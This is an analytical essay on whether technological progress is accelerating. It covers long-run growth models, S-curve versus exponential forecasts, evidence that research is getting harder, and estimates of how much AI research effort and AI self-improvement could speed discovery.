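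Hanson suggested that a faster mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. Alternatively, a larger economy may get more chances to discover one. Under either explanation, growth would bring the next transition nearer without any change in human intelligence. Transitions can also differ in speed. Farming competed with hunting for land and labour and replaced it fairly sharply, whereas industry and farming helped each other, so industry took over gradually.

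The model fits the data with an average error of 1.7 per cent. A single smoothly accelerating curve had an error of 10 per cent and reached infinity in 2004. A better-known curve of that kind, published by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues in 1960, predicted an infinite human population on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth has slowed a great deal since 1960.

But a good fit is easier to achieve than it sounds. Hanson had 54 data points, only two of them from before 10,000 BC, and he took the early output figures from population estimates. In a forum discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, someone who has modelled long-run growth commented that the data are so bad that "fancy math" may not give more insight than a verbal debate. The same person pointed out that every curve fits if the only requirement is a curve plus some error.

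As a more demanding test, Hanson refitted his models using only data up to 1900 and used them to predict how much world output would grow by 2000. The actual increase was 37-fold. His preferred version predicted 22-fold, mainly because it put the arrival of the industrial mode in 2060 instead of 2020. A simpler version with four modes came much closer, at 35-fold, but it requires an additional mode between farming and industry, with a doubling time of 58 years, and Hanson found it hard to say what this mode represented.

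Growth since 2000 provides another check on the preferred version. When a new mode catches up with the old one, overall growth in the formula is the average of their two rates. For 2020 that average is about 5.5 per cent a year, and rising. World output grew by little more than 3 per cent a year in the years before and after the pandemic, so the expected acceleration is late and may not come.

### The dispute between Kurzweil and Modis

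In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis (2002) assembled 13 sets of turning points from the big bang to the present. He found that an S-curve described them better than an exponential and concluded that the rate of change had already reached its maximum. Kurzweil drew the opposite conclusion from largely the same evidence in *The Singularity Is Near*. According to Fisher and Severini, Modis's early research supplied much of that book's data.

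The first part of an S-curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, calculated that the two differ by 15 per cent only once growth has reached 13 per cent of its ceiling. Cumulative oil production in the United States looked exponential from 1859 to 1951, before its growth slowed.

Kurzweil accepts that individual trends level off, but argues that new S-curves take over and that the general levelling-off is too far off to matter. Modis answers that a series of small S-curves sits inside a larger one, which also has a ceiling. In his model, the small curves are longest in the middle of the large one and become shorter as it nears its end. He gives the example of a worker on a computer maker's loading dock who sees the names on the boxes change three times as often as before. On Modis's figures, this means that the underlying technology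 is about 87 per cent exhausted, though the worker might take it for rapid progress.

If Modis is right, shorter intervals could be a symptom of approaching stagnation, with each new product adding less than the last. The size of each gain therefore matters as much as its timing. Modis does not explain precisely what would make the large curve level off. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* suggests limits on how fast a society can learn and extract energy.

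Modis's method has failed before. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to the number of internet users and concluded that the United States had already reached its ceiling, at 72 per cent of the population. He expected the European Union to level off not much above 67 per cent, and the rest of the world to rise from 18 to 33 per cent in ten years. Fisher and Severini put American use at around 92 per cent and say it is still increasing.

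Modis treated the forecast as a rough idea and allowed for a new S-curve after about a decade of slow growth. This weakens his case against Kurzweil, because if another S-curve can begin whenever growth passes the ceiling, the ceiling is not much of a prediction and the outcome looks like the cascade that Kurzweil described. An S-curve was a sensible choice for internet use, which has a natural maximum of 100 per cent, but nobody knows whether technology as a whole has a maximum or where it would be.

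### The choice of milestones

Modis's later work shows how much the results depend on which milestones are chosen. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) uses 14 milestones, beginning with the control of fire 700,000 years ago. The ten most recent are listed below.

| Milestone | Approximate date | Years since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture and first cities | 8070 BC | 29,930 |
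| Wheel and writing | 3450 BC | 4,620 |
| Classical thought, democracy | 536 BC | 2,914 |
| Zero and decimals | 585 | 1,121 |
| Printing, Renaissance, scientific method | 1513 | 928 |
| Industrial revolution | 1800 | 287 |
| Modern physics, electricity, cars, aircraft | 1903 | 103 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 1949 | 46 |
| Internet, genome sequencing | 1995 | 46 |
| AI, big data, social media | 2023 | 28 |

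The gaps shrink enormously over the table, but the last few shrink much less. Modis reads this as the top of a bell-shaped curve. He assumes all the milestones are equally important and that importance is complexity multiplied by duration, so the complexity a milestone adds is one divided by the gap that follows it. A shorter gap then means more complexity by definition. The bell curve fits well, with an R² of 0.98, but its peak falls between the thirteenth and fourteenth milestones. Nearly all the data lie on the rising side, where an S-curve and an exponential look alike. Modis warned in 2012 that a high correlation does not make a curve a good description of the data.

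Modis says the transformations he selected are widely recognised, and he checked them against lists by Nobel laureates and other reputable sources. Those checks guard against personal whims, but lists of transformations, like lists of bottlenecks, still tend to cover recent times in more detail. Suppose writers in the year 2000 pick events from 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years earlier, so that the gaps halve at each step. Writers in 1500 with the same habit would produce the same pattern, but their gaps would shrink towards 1500. The pattern would come from how people remember history, whether or not progress had sped up.

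Comparing milestone lists from different centuries could separate the two effects. If progress really accelerated towards the present, an old list should show less crowding near its own date than a modern one. The impression of acceleration dates back at least to 1904, when the historian Henry Adams proposed a "Law of Acceleration", starting from the doubling rate of coal extraction. According to Fisher and Severini, he later predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

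The intervals also depend on how events are grouped. Electricity, the telephone, radio, the car and the aeroplane share a single entry at 1903, while the internet and genome sequencing share another at 1995. Splitting the 1903 entry into separate events would make the decades around it the fastest in history and the period since then a slowdown.

AI also changed the list of milestones. In a paper looking back at *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* after twenty years, Modis argued that an exponential trend would have produced milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had appeared. His S-curve put the next one at about 2033, possibly a cluster that included AI, and Modis (2022) expected another around 2078. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) treated AI as the latest milestone and expected the next in 2050–2052. AI therefore came about ten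 years earlier than his S-curve predicted but later than the exponential trend required, so neither curve predicted its timing well.

### Slower growth in rich countries

Hanson's output series and the city data do not depend on anyone's choice of milestones, but they face a different objection. If major bottlenecks were being overcome at ever shorter intervals, and each time productivity rose by a similar proportion, productivity growth should be speeding up. But in most industrialised countries it has been slower since about 1970 than in the decades before.

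That does not rule out shrinking intervals, because hurdles might be coming sooner but bringing smaller gains, as in Modis's example of the loading dock. It does count against Kurzweil's view, which needs the intervals to shrink without the gains getting smaller. One could reply that half a century is a short time in a record of thousands of years. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds it unclear whether to give more weight to the very long acceleration or to the recent stagnation. For the next few decades, the recent figures seem the safer guide, since they are far more accurate and come from economies like today's.

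### Predictions that could be checked

Kurzweil has repeatedly claimed that by 2029 an AI will be able to do anything a human can do, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. The 2029 claim will be fairly easy to judge, but even if it comes true, that would not show that intervals had been shrinking before AI. Modis's curve implies a milestone around 2050, followed by a longer gap than the one before it. That will be difficult to judge unless someone defines "milestone" in advance.

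Hanson's forecast is the most dramatic. If the next growth mode speeds up growth as much as earlier ones did, the world economy would double every one to three weeks, or in days according to the December 2000 version of Hanson's paper. In his illustration, a new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, and within six years the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. The forecast is much weaker on timing. If the industrial mode had lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming, it would have ended in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting put the transition at 2067, 2075 or 2120.

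In *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson restates his forecast that within a century or so the economy will shift, in less than five years, to doubling at least once a month. A reader objected that "within a century or so" is a weak prediction because most people who heard it will die before it can be proved wrong. Hanson also proposed testing the model against the past. It implies that growth sped up smoothly between about 100,000 and 5,000 years ago, with no sudden revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago, and he cited finds of stone-pointed spears and early settlements as support. These finds suggest a gradual change, but other models of gradual change would also predict them.

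The city model is the easiest to test now, because the world has thousands of cities. Larger cities should have shorter growth cycles, with lengths proportional to N^(1−β), and the β that fits those cycles should match the β for wages or output in the same country. A study of a few hundred cities would be far more informative than the New York example.

For the world as a whole, the same formula predicts that the interval between major innovations shrinks by only about 3 per cent if the population rises from 8 to 10 billion and β is 1.15. Population growth alone would therefore not explain a sharp fall in the intervals over the next few decades. AI Impacts points to machines that can replace human labour as a possible cause. Birth rates fall as countries become richer, which limits how fast a human population can grow, but this limit might not apply in a world with such machines.

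## Rising difficulty against growing research effort

The city model gives a deadline for each innovation but leaves out how much work the innovation takes. If each innovation takes more work than the one before, a society with a fixed number of researchers will produce them more and more slowly. The intervals between innovations shrink only if research effort, meaning the total work that people, AI systems and their computers put into discovery, grows faster than the difficulty.

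### How much harder research has become

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tried to measure the difficulty. They split growth into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

If 1,000 researchers once produced growth of 2 per cent a year and it now takes 2,000 to produce the same growth, research productivity has halved. To measure effort, Bloom and colleagues divided research spending by the average earnings of men with a university degree, which gives the number of graduates the money could have hired. The measure includes the cost of laboratory equipment and gives less weight to weaker researchers because they earn less.

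In the United States, research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while growth in total factor productivity (TFP) fell by a little under half. Research productivity therefore fell 41-fold. It halved about every 13 years, so the country had to double its research effort that often to keep growth steady. Most of the narrower fields that Bloom and colleagues examined followed the same pattern.

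| What researchers were improving | Period | Rise in effort | Fall in research productivity | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFP, whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold | 13 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 10 |
| Corn yield (seed research only) | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 7 |
| Corn yield (seeds and crop protection) | 1969–2009 | 5-fold | 12-fold | 11 |
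| Wheat yield (seed research only) | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold | 11 |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold | 20 |
| Deaths from breast cancer (clinical trials) | 1975–2006 | 16-fold | 23-fold | 7 |

Crop yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, at a fairly even pace, while the number of researchers working to raise them multiplied. Bloom and colleagues estimated that each published cancer trial saved more than eight years of life per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006.

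Research productivity does not always fall. Cancer research became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so a field can get easier before it gets harder. Research productivity for cotton rose over the whole period if the count includes work on pests and weeds. New drug approvals per researcher also recovered after 2007.

Research productivity across the whole economy has also fallen steeply, even though the measure includes new industries. This counts against the objection, in line with Kurzweil's S-curves, that inventors keep opening up new technologies, such as electric power after steam and gene editing after the semiconductor. The measure is rough because the spending behind it covers films, music and books as well as research, and leaves out research done abroad. Bloom and colleagues argue that reasonable corrections would not remove a decline this large.

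Whether research productivity is falling can depend on how progress is defined. Bloom and colleagues count an improvement as a percentage of what already exists. By this measure, a team of plant breeders that adds two bushels an acre every year is becoming less productive, because two bushels is a smaller percentage of a larger harvest. Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper. In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review for the OECD, Clancy finds considerable agreement about what the data show when researchers measure progress this way, despite the intense debate.

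### The obstacles behind Moore's law

Computer chips are the best-known case. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. To keep up that pace, engineers have had to overcome a series of obstacles, each of which threatened to stop the trend, though the doublings look effortless on a graph.

| Obstacle | How chipmakers got past it | Reached leading products |
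|---|---|---|
| Circuits drew current all the time and overheated | CMOS circuits, which use little power except when switching | mid-1980s |
| Thin aluminium wires slowed the signals | Copper wires | 1998 |
| Higher clock speeds produced too much heat | Several processor cores on one chip | 2005 |
| The insulation inside transistors became so thin that current leaked through it | A new insulator containing hafnium | 2007 |
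| Flat transistors leaked current when switched off | Transistors with an upright fin | 2012 |
| The light used to print circuits was too coarse for the finest patterns | Extreme ultraviolet light | 2019 |

The gaps between these dates show no steady trend, and choosing different obstacles would give different gaps. Chipmakers never cleared the third obstacle, and clock speeds have risen little since 2005. They worked around it by adding cores, which helps only when software can divide its work among them.

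Researchers formed the first images with extreme ultraviolet light in the mid-1980s, more than thirty years before phones contained chips made with it. If the work had begun only when the older light became inadequate, the industry might have waited decades for a replacement. The wait was short because chipmakers were already paying for several future solutions at once, which takes a large and growing research budget.

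Bloom and colleagues estimate that research effort on computer chips grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, a figure they kept in the version of their paper published in 2020. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times over the same years. Each doubling therefore took about 15 per cent more researchers than the last, a small increase that compounded to the 18-fold growth.

The 18-fold figure depends on whose research counts. Narrower and broader definitions of the industry give anything from 8-fold to 26-fold, and Intel's research alone gives 347-fold. The blog Nintil raises the possibility that some companies, Intel in particular, got worse at research. Intel's extreme figure is more simply explained by its starting point in 1971, when the firm was new and accounted for only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research spending. Still, the data cannot separate the effects of harder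 problems from those of worse management. The difference matters for forecasts because better organisation could recover productivity lost to bad management, but would not make the physics of small transistors any easier.

### When the intervals shrink

A short equation connects difficulty and effort. Let *A* be the level of technology, *R* research effort and *b* the difficulty, meaning how quickly research gets harder as technology advances:

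dA/dt = R·A^(1−b)

Here dA/dt is the amount of technology added per year. Dividing by *A* gives a growth rate of R·A^(−b), so A^(−b) is research productivity. If *b* is 0, research never gets harder. If *b* is 1, research productivity halves each time technology doubles. With constant effort, the time *T* that technology takes to double from level *A* is:

T = (2^b − 1)·A^b / (b·R)

The next doubling starts from 2*A*, which makes the right-hand side 2^b times as large. At constant effort, each doubling therefore takes 2^b times as long as the one before. If effort rises *m*-fold from one doubling to the next, the interval changes by a factor of 2^b/m. Doublings speed up only when *m* is greater than 2^b.

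Suppose *b* is 1 and the first doubling takes ten years.

| | First doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort stays the same | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years |
| Effort doubles each time | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| Effort quadruples each time | 10 years | 5 years | 2.5 years |

Research gets harder at the same rate in all three rows, and only the effort differs. This is why the essay *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* can accept the evidence of Bloom and colleagues without accepting the gloomy conclusion many readers draw from it.

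The equation counts doublings and the hurdle-race model counts bottlenecks, so treating the interval between bottlenecks as a doubling time assumes that a new bottleneck appears about once per doubling. Nobody has shown this, though Fisher and Severini's scheme, in which bottlenecks appear in proportion to the level of technology, makes a similar assumption.

Bloom and colleagues estimated *b* by dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth in technology. Their estimates imply very different requirements.

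| | *b* | Rise in effort per doubling that keeps intervals constant |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 0.2 | 1.15-fold |
| TFP, whole US economy | 3.4 | about 11-fold |
| Corn yield (seeds and crop protection) | 4.5 | about 23-fold |
| Corn yield (seed research only) | 7.2 | about 150-fold |

Chips have by far the lowest *b*, even though the field's research productivity has halved every ten years. Productivity fell because demand for better chips drew in so many researchers that the field went through its doublings quickly, and each doubling made the next one slightly harder.

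These values also depend on the unit of progress. A chip with a million times as many transistors isn't a million times as useful. If usefulness grew with the square root of the number of transistors, *b* for chips would be 0.4 when measured by usefulness. A low *b* can therefore mean that a field is easy to improve, or that its usual measure overstates progress.

The equation implies that if effort grows at a steady percentage rate, the intervals eventually settle at *b* times the doubling time of effort. With *b* at 3.4 and effort doubling every 13 years, TFP doubles every 44 years, which is close to its historical pace. If effort began to double every year, the intervals would shrink to 3.4 years and stay there. Very fast but steady growth in AI research effort would thus shorten the intervals by a large factor, but they would keep shrinking only if the growth rate of effort kept rising,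 as it might if AI systems improved themselves.

### Difficulty depends on progress, not on the date

In the equation, research productivity depends only on how far technology has already advanced. A burst of effort uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so research productivity also falls sooner. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the 13-year halving as a fixed schedule and subtract about 5 per cent a year from whatever AI contributes.

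In the example with *b* at 1, three doublings take 70 years at constant effort and 17.5 years if effort quadruples after each doubling. Research productivity falls to an eighth of its starting value in both cases, and the total effort is also the same. The faster route takes 10 years at the original level of effort, 5 years at four times that level and 2.5 years at sixteen times, which is equivalent to 70 years at the original level.

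This holds for any value of *b*, because progress in the equation depends only on the total effort spent so far. If research effort would otherwise have grown by 4 per cent a year, the next century would use as much effort as 1,260 years at today's level. To make the same progress in ten years, researchers would have to fit all of that effort into the decade.

### A century of progress in a decade

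MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could supply that much effort. They measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers needed to make the same contribution.

1. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year.
2. AI research effort grows at least 25-fold a year. The computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold, and the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about 10-fold.
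3. AI effort will probably match human effort within two decades, and perhaps well within one.
4. It will then keep growing quickly for at least another decade.
5. A century of progress in that decade requires total research effort to rise about 600-fold.
6. Even a cautious forecast of the growth in AI effort is far higher than that.

MacAskill and Moorhouse cite prices as evidence for the falling cost in step 2. When GPT-3.5 came out in late 2022, developers paid $20 per million tokens, the word fragments a language model processes. Less than three years later, a faster and better model cost about 4 cents per million tokens, a 500-fold drop.

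They also say that AI effort is growing 600 times faster than human effort. This figure compares annual growth of 2,400 per cent with 4 per cent, and is unrelated to the 600-fold rise in step 5. Comparing annual percentages exaggerates the contrast. At these rates AI effort doubles every 11 weeks and human effort about every 18 years. Measured by doubling time, AI effort still grows about 80 times faster.

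With growth that fast, AI could suddenly go from a minor contributor to the main one. Suppose AI effort now equals 0.1 per cent of human effort. After a year of 25-fold growth it would equal 2.5 per cent, which would be hard to notice in any statistic. After two years it would reach 62.5 per cent, and after three it would be nearly 16 times human effort. The lack of a visible speed-up today is therefore weak evidence against the argument.

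Step 4 has two versions. In the conservative one, the largest training runs have stopped growing, computing power for running models doubles each year, and better algorithms multiply the work done per unit of computing power by 2.5 each year. AI effort then grows about 5-fold a year, or ten million-fold in a decade. In the aggressive version, it grows 25-fold a year, partly because AI improves its own software, or a hundred trillion-fold in a decade.

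MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate the 600-fold requirement in step 5 from a model that includes two kinds of diminishing returns. The first, "fishing out", is the rising difficulty that Bloom and colleagues measured. The second, "stepping on toes", is the waste from many researchers working in parallel. The equation in the previous sections includes only the first kind but gives a similar answer. To fit 1,260 years' worth of today's effort into ten years of steady growth, effort would have to grow about 850-fold. If human effort would otherwise have grown by 3 per cent a year instead of 4, the requirement would be about 365-fold.

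The same equation converts the conservative ten million-fold increase into about 316 years of progress, which is consistent with MacAskill and Moorhouse's claim of more than three hundred. They put the conservative increase at ten billion-fold in one place, but the growth rates they list multiply to ten million, and their claim of three centuries fits the smaller number.

They then raise the required increase in research effort to 10,000-fold to allow for the slowdown from physical experiments and equipment. The conservative forecast is still a thousand times higher than that. If AI effort and human effort are interchangeable, rising difficulty alone will not prevent a century of progress in a decade.

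AI researchers have been less confident about the timing. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey in which people who had published in the field were asked to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance that technological progress would become dramatically faster within two years after that, and an 80 per cent chance within thirty years. The answers had hardly changed since 2016. They are opinions about a hypothetical, given before most of the recent advances in AI, but they suggest that many specialists expect something to slow the process even after machines can do all the thinking.

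### DeepMind's estimate of effective compute

The DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein et al.) gives a more recent and lower estimate of AI growth. It measures growth in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware. If a new algorithm does the same job with a third of the computation, effective compute triples.

The computing power that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for the past decade or longer, investment in hardware about 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms about 3-fold. Multiplied together, these trends increase effective compute 11.25-fold a year, or about 10-fold when rounded down. If 10-fold growth continued for ten years, effective compute would grow ten billion-fold. For every AI system running today, its owner could then run more copies than there are people on Earth.

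Much of the gap between 10-fold and 25-fold comes from how the two teams count hardware growth. Genewein and colleagues count it once, while MacAskill and Moorhouse count it twice, because more hardware both trains better models and runs more of them. Counting it twice can be legitimate, since a better-trained model often does the same work with less computation. But their method assumes that doubling the effective compute used in training halves the computation needed to run a model of a given ability, a rule they describe as very rough.

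Genewein and colleagues caution that each of the three growth rates is uncertain and that multiplying them compounds the uncertainty. They place their 10-fold estimate at the low end of published estimates, and one study they cite puts the gain from algorithms alone at about 6-fold a year. But investment can't grow 2.5-fold a year indefinitely. Without that growth, they expect the cost of a fixed amount of AI work to fall at least 4-fold a year, so a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost a little under a thousand dollars in ten years.

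Even at that slower rate, a laboratory with a fixed budget would get a million times as much AI work after a decade. By the equation, a century of progress requires effort only to double each year, or slightly less. An error in the estimated growth rate of AI is therefore unlikely to change the answer unless growth nearly stops.

It is much less certain that more computing power will lead to correspondingly more research. Genewein and colleagues warn that exponential growth in effective compute might bring only linear growth in what AI systems can do. More advanced systems may also each need far more computing power, so fewer of them could run. And companies may use much of the new capacity for other things, such as defending their networks against attackers who have the same AI.

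### Can AI effort replace human effort?

The century-in-a-decade argument adds AI effort to human effort as if the two were interchangeable. That assumption is safe only if AI can do every part of the research. MacAskill and Moorhouse define parity as the point at which AI systems can collectively do "almost all the research-relevant cognitive work that humans can". The word "almost" matters if research tasks are complements, because the tasks AI can't do would then limit overall progress.

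Making a century of progress in ten years takes, on average, 126 times today's research effort. If AI did every research step instantly except one, and all human researchers moved to that step, research could reach 126 times its present speed only if that step makes up at most 0.8 per cent of the work today. That is about 20 minutes of a 40-hour week.

MacAskill and Moorhouse allow an extra factor of ten for experiments and equipment, but this doesn't remove the problem. If an input is a true complement to thinking, a shortage of it limits progress no matter how much thinking is added. Their allowance makes sense only if more thinking can partly substitute for the missing experiments and equipment.

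Some argue that abundant cognitive labour from AI could make experiments less of a bottleneck to research. It would make sense to spend the equivalent of millions of years of thinking on designing the most informative experiments and analysing their results. AI researchers could also reanalyse old data, replace some experiments with simulations and direct people to run more of the experiments that remain. These are plausible ways to ease the bottleneck, though they help less with clinical trials.

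MacAskill and Moorhouse also reply that overall progress is an average across fields, so the slowest field does not determine the overall rate. The fields that rely mostly on reasoning and simulation could together supply a century's worth of progress even if high-energy physics made none. Economists who emphasize weak links disagree, because they think the slow inputs dominate. Both sides can be right because they are measuring different things. If mathematics advanced quickly, a count of discoveries would rise sharply, but a measure of what people can build and buy might rise much less, because improving a product such as a car still requires improving slower-moving components such as the battery.

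Researcher-years saved on one task are a poor measure of the effort added to research as a whole. For example, AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, has predicted more than 200 million protein structures. MacAskill and Moorhouse say this would in some ways have taken millions of researcher-years by experiment, and they put the number of working researchers in the world at about ten million. If AlphaFold's output had counted in full as general research effort, it would have been comparable to a large part of the world's research for a year. Biology did not advance by that much, because a protein's shape is only one of the things a biologist needs to know.

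A system that can do nearly everything a researcher does would be much harder to dismiss in this way. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how large the last research steps left to humans will be and how long humans will still be needed for them.

### Do more copies mean more discoveries?

Even if AI can fully replace a human researcher, each copy may contribute less when a billion are running. Economists represent this with an exponent, λ, so that R researchers supply R^λ of useful effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much. If it is 0.5, they produce only 41 per cent more, because they repeat one another's work or move on to less promising ideas. When λ is below 1, the same total effort produces less progress in ten years than over a century, so compressing a century of progress into a decade can take much more total effort.

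| λ | Gain in useful effort from doubling the researchers | Rise in effort over ten years that yields a century of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | about 850-fold |
| 0.75 | 68% | about 2,600-fold |
| 0.5 | 41% | about 25,000-fold |
| 0.25 | 19% | about 30 million-fold |

The conservative ten-million-fold forecast passes the test in the first three rows and fails in the last. The break-even λ is about 0.27. Duplication alone would have to be severe to defeat the argument, but milder duplication could do so in combination with the human steps described above.

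Bloom and colleagues report that economists have not agreed on the value of λ, and that one economist even considers a value above 1, since researchers can learn from one another. Their main calculations use 1, partly because they expect less duplication when the number of researchers rises gradually than when it doubles within a year. That reasoning counts against a high λ for AI, where research effort would grow 5-fold a year even in the conservative forecast.

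Copies of a single AI system may also lack one of the advantages of a human group. According to Genewein and colleagues, human groups outperform individuals for two main reasons: they can do many things in parallel, and their members specialise in different things. A million copies of one model can clearly work in parallel. Genewein and colleagues list as an open research question whether the copies could also specialise, perhaps by starting from different instructions. If all the copies share a blind spot, they may all fail on the same problems.

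AI copies could avoid some of the duplication that occurs among human researchers, much of which happens because rival teams keep their work secret or take years to publish it. Copies that belong to one company could share each result, including each failure, almost at once. Competing companies would still duplicate each other's work, however, and they might all be running similar models.

MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a company could use its computing power to run fewer but more capable systems, or to let each one think for longer, instead of running more copies. In some fields, they note, exceptional people are hundreds of times more productive than their colleagues, although human brains and years of schooling differ only modestly. One researcher who thinks a hundred times faster also avoids the duplicated work that occurs when a hundred researchers work in parallel. The value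 of λ for human researchers may therefore understate what AI could do, provided that extra computing power keeps producing better or faster thought and not just more of it.

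## Whether AI speeds up its own improvement

If AI shortens the intervals between bottlenecks, the effect should appear first in AI research, because many experiments in the field run entirely on computers and researchers can immediately use a better model to help develop its successor. The intervals are also most likely to keep shrinking in AI research, since each improvement in AI could speed up the search for the next one.

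### The feedback loop

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out how strong this effect would have to be. They model algorithmic efficiency, which rises when researchers find a way to train an equally capable AI model with less computing power. By one simple measure, it rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Better algorithms produce a more capable AI model from the same computers, and that model helps researchers improve the algorithms further.

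Three elasticities determine whether the loop gathers speed. In the formula below, "discovery" means the amount of algorithmic efficiency that researchers add per year:

total elasticity = s + d × c

- *s* is the percentage change in discovery when algorithms are one per cent better and everything else, including the ability of the AI models, stays the same. It is usually below 1 because later improvements are harder to find. In terms of the difficulty *b* from the previous section, *s* is 1 − b.
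- *c* is the percentage by which AI capability rises when algorithms improve by one per cent.
- *d* is the percentage by which discovery rises when AI capability rises by one per cent.

When the total exceeds 1, progress accelerates even if staff and computers don't grow, because each one per cent improvement in algorithms raises the yearly addition by more than one per cent.

| s | d × c | Total elasticity | Time for the next doubling of efficiency |
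|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 15% longer than the last |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | the same |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 13% shorter than the last |

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that once a machine could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". In the hurdle-race model, however, even fully automated research would slow down if the difficulty of finding improvements rose fast enough. Progress could also start to accelerate while people were still doing part of the work.

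The formula also leaves out money. A company with better AI can earn more and buy more chips and data, which could accelerate progress even if the loop through algorithms were too weak to do so. Cunningham and colleagues include this effect in a larger model, but they don't try to measure it, partly because they expect it to work more slowly.

### Fifteen per cent against nine

To estimate how strong the loop is today, Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number.

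1. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. One per cent more effort has therefore brought about one per cent more efficiency.
2. Across past models, doubling the computing power used in training has added about 4.5 ECI points. If better algorithms work like extra computing power, one more point takes about 15 per cent more efficiency, and so about 15 per cent more research effort.
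3. For the loop to sustain itself, a model that scores one point higher has to give back at least that 15 per cent, with the same staff and computers.

Claude Opus 4.8, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. By this calculation, Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research effort by 15 per cent.

The comparison figure of 9 per cent comes from a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. A little over a year later, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had raised their output fourfold. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compound gain of 9 per cent per point. At 15 per cent per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude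 that the loop is probably too weak to sustain itself now but is getting stronger.

The 9 per cent figure could easily be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. In a survey by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, technical workers reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, and a twofold gain would be only 4.4 per cent per point. Staff time is also only one input to research, so total effort rises by less than staff output. The calculation also combines figures for two different models, since the staff were rating Claude Mythos Preview and the 16 points are the lead of Opus 4.8. But the 9 per cent is an average, and the recent rate could be higher. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the rate would be 19 per cent per point, which is above the threshold.

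The threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and the estimates Cunningham and colleagues list differ widely. Some cover only pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, and others cover the whole process. The table varies this rate and keeps Cunningham and colleagues' other assumptions.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Gain per ECI point needed |
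|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | pretraining, small models | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | pretraining, largest models | 18% |
| 3-fold | pretraining (the figure they use) | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | whole process | 13% |
| 10-fold | whole process, a 2026 estimate | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9 per cent would be enough. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started below 1 per cent to grow that much, but research effort may still now be growing much faster than threefold a year. These numbers reasonably support the answer "not yet", but changing one disputed input could reverse it.

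### What the laboratories report

Most of the direct evidence about AI's part in AI research comes from companies that sell AI. The fourfold figure, for example, is the median answer from 130 research staff polled in March, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). They compared their output using Mythos Preview with what they thought they would produce without AI. Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower. It also reports that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

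Anthropic gives every new model the same exercise, which is to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that the result depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it should not be read as a speed-up of real training. The results are good evidence of rapid improvement at one kind of work, where someone else has set the goal and a computer can check each attempt within minutes.

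Choosing what to work on is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when the researcher chose a poor next step, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, compared the suggestions with the researchers' choices. It judged the suggestion better 51 per cent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 per cent of the time for Mythos Preview. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20 per cent of the time.

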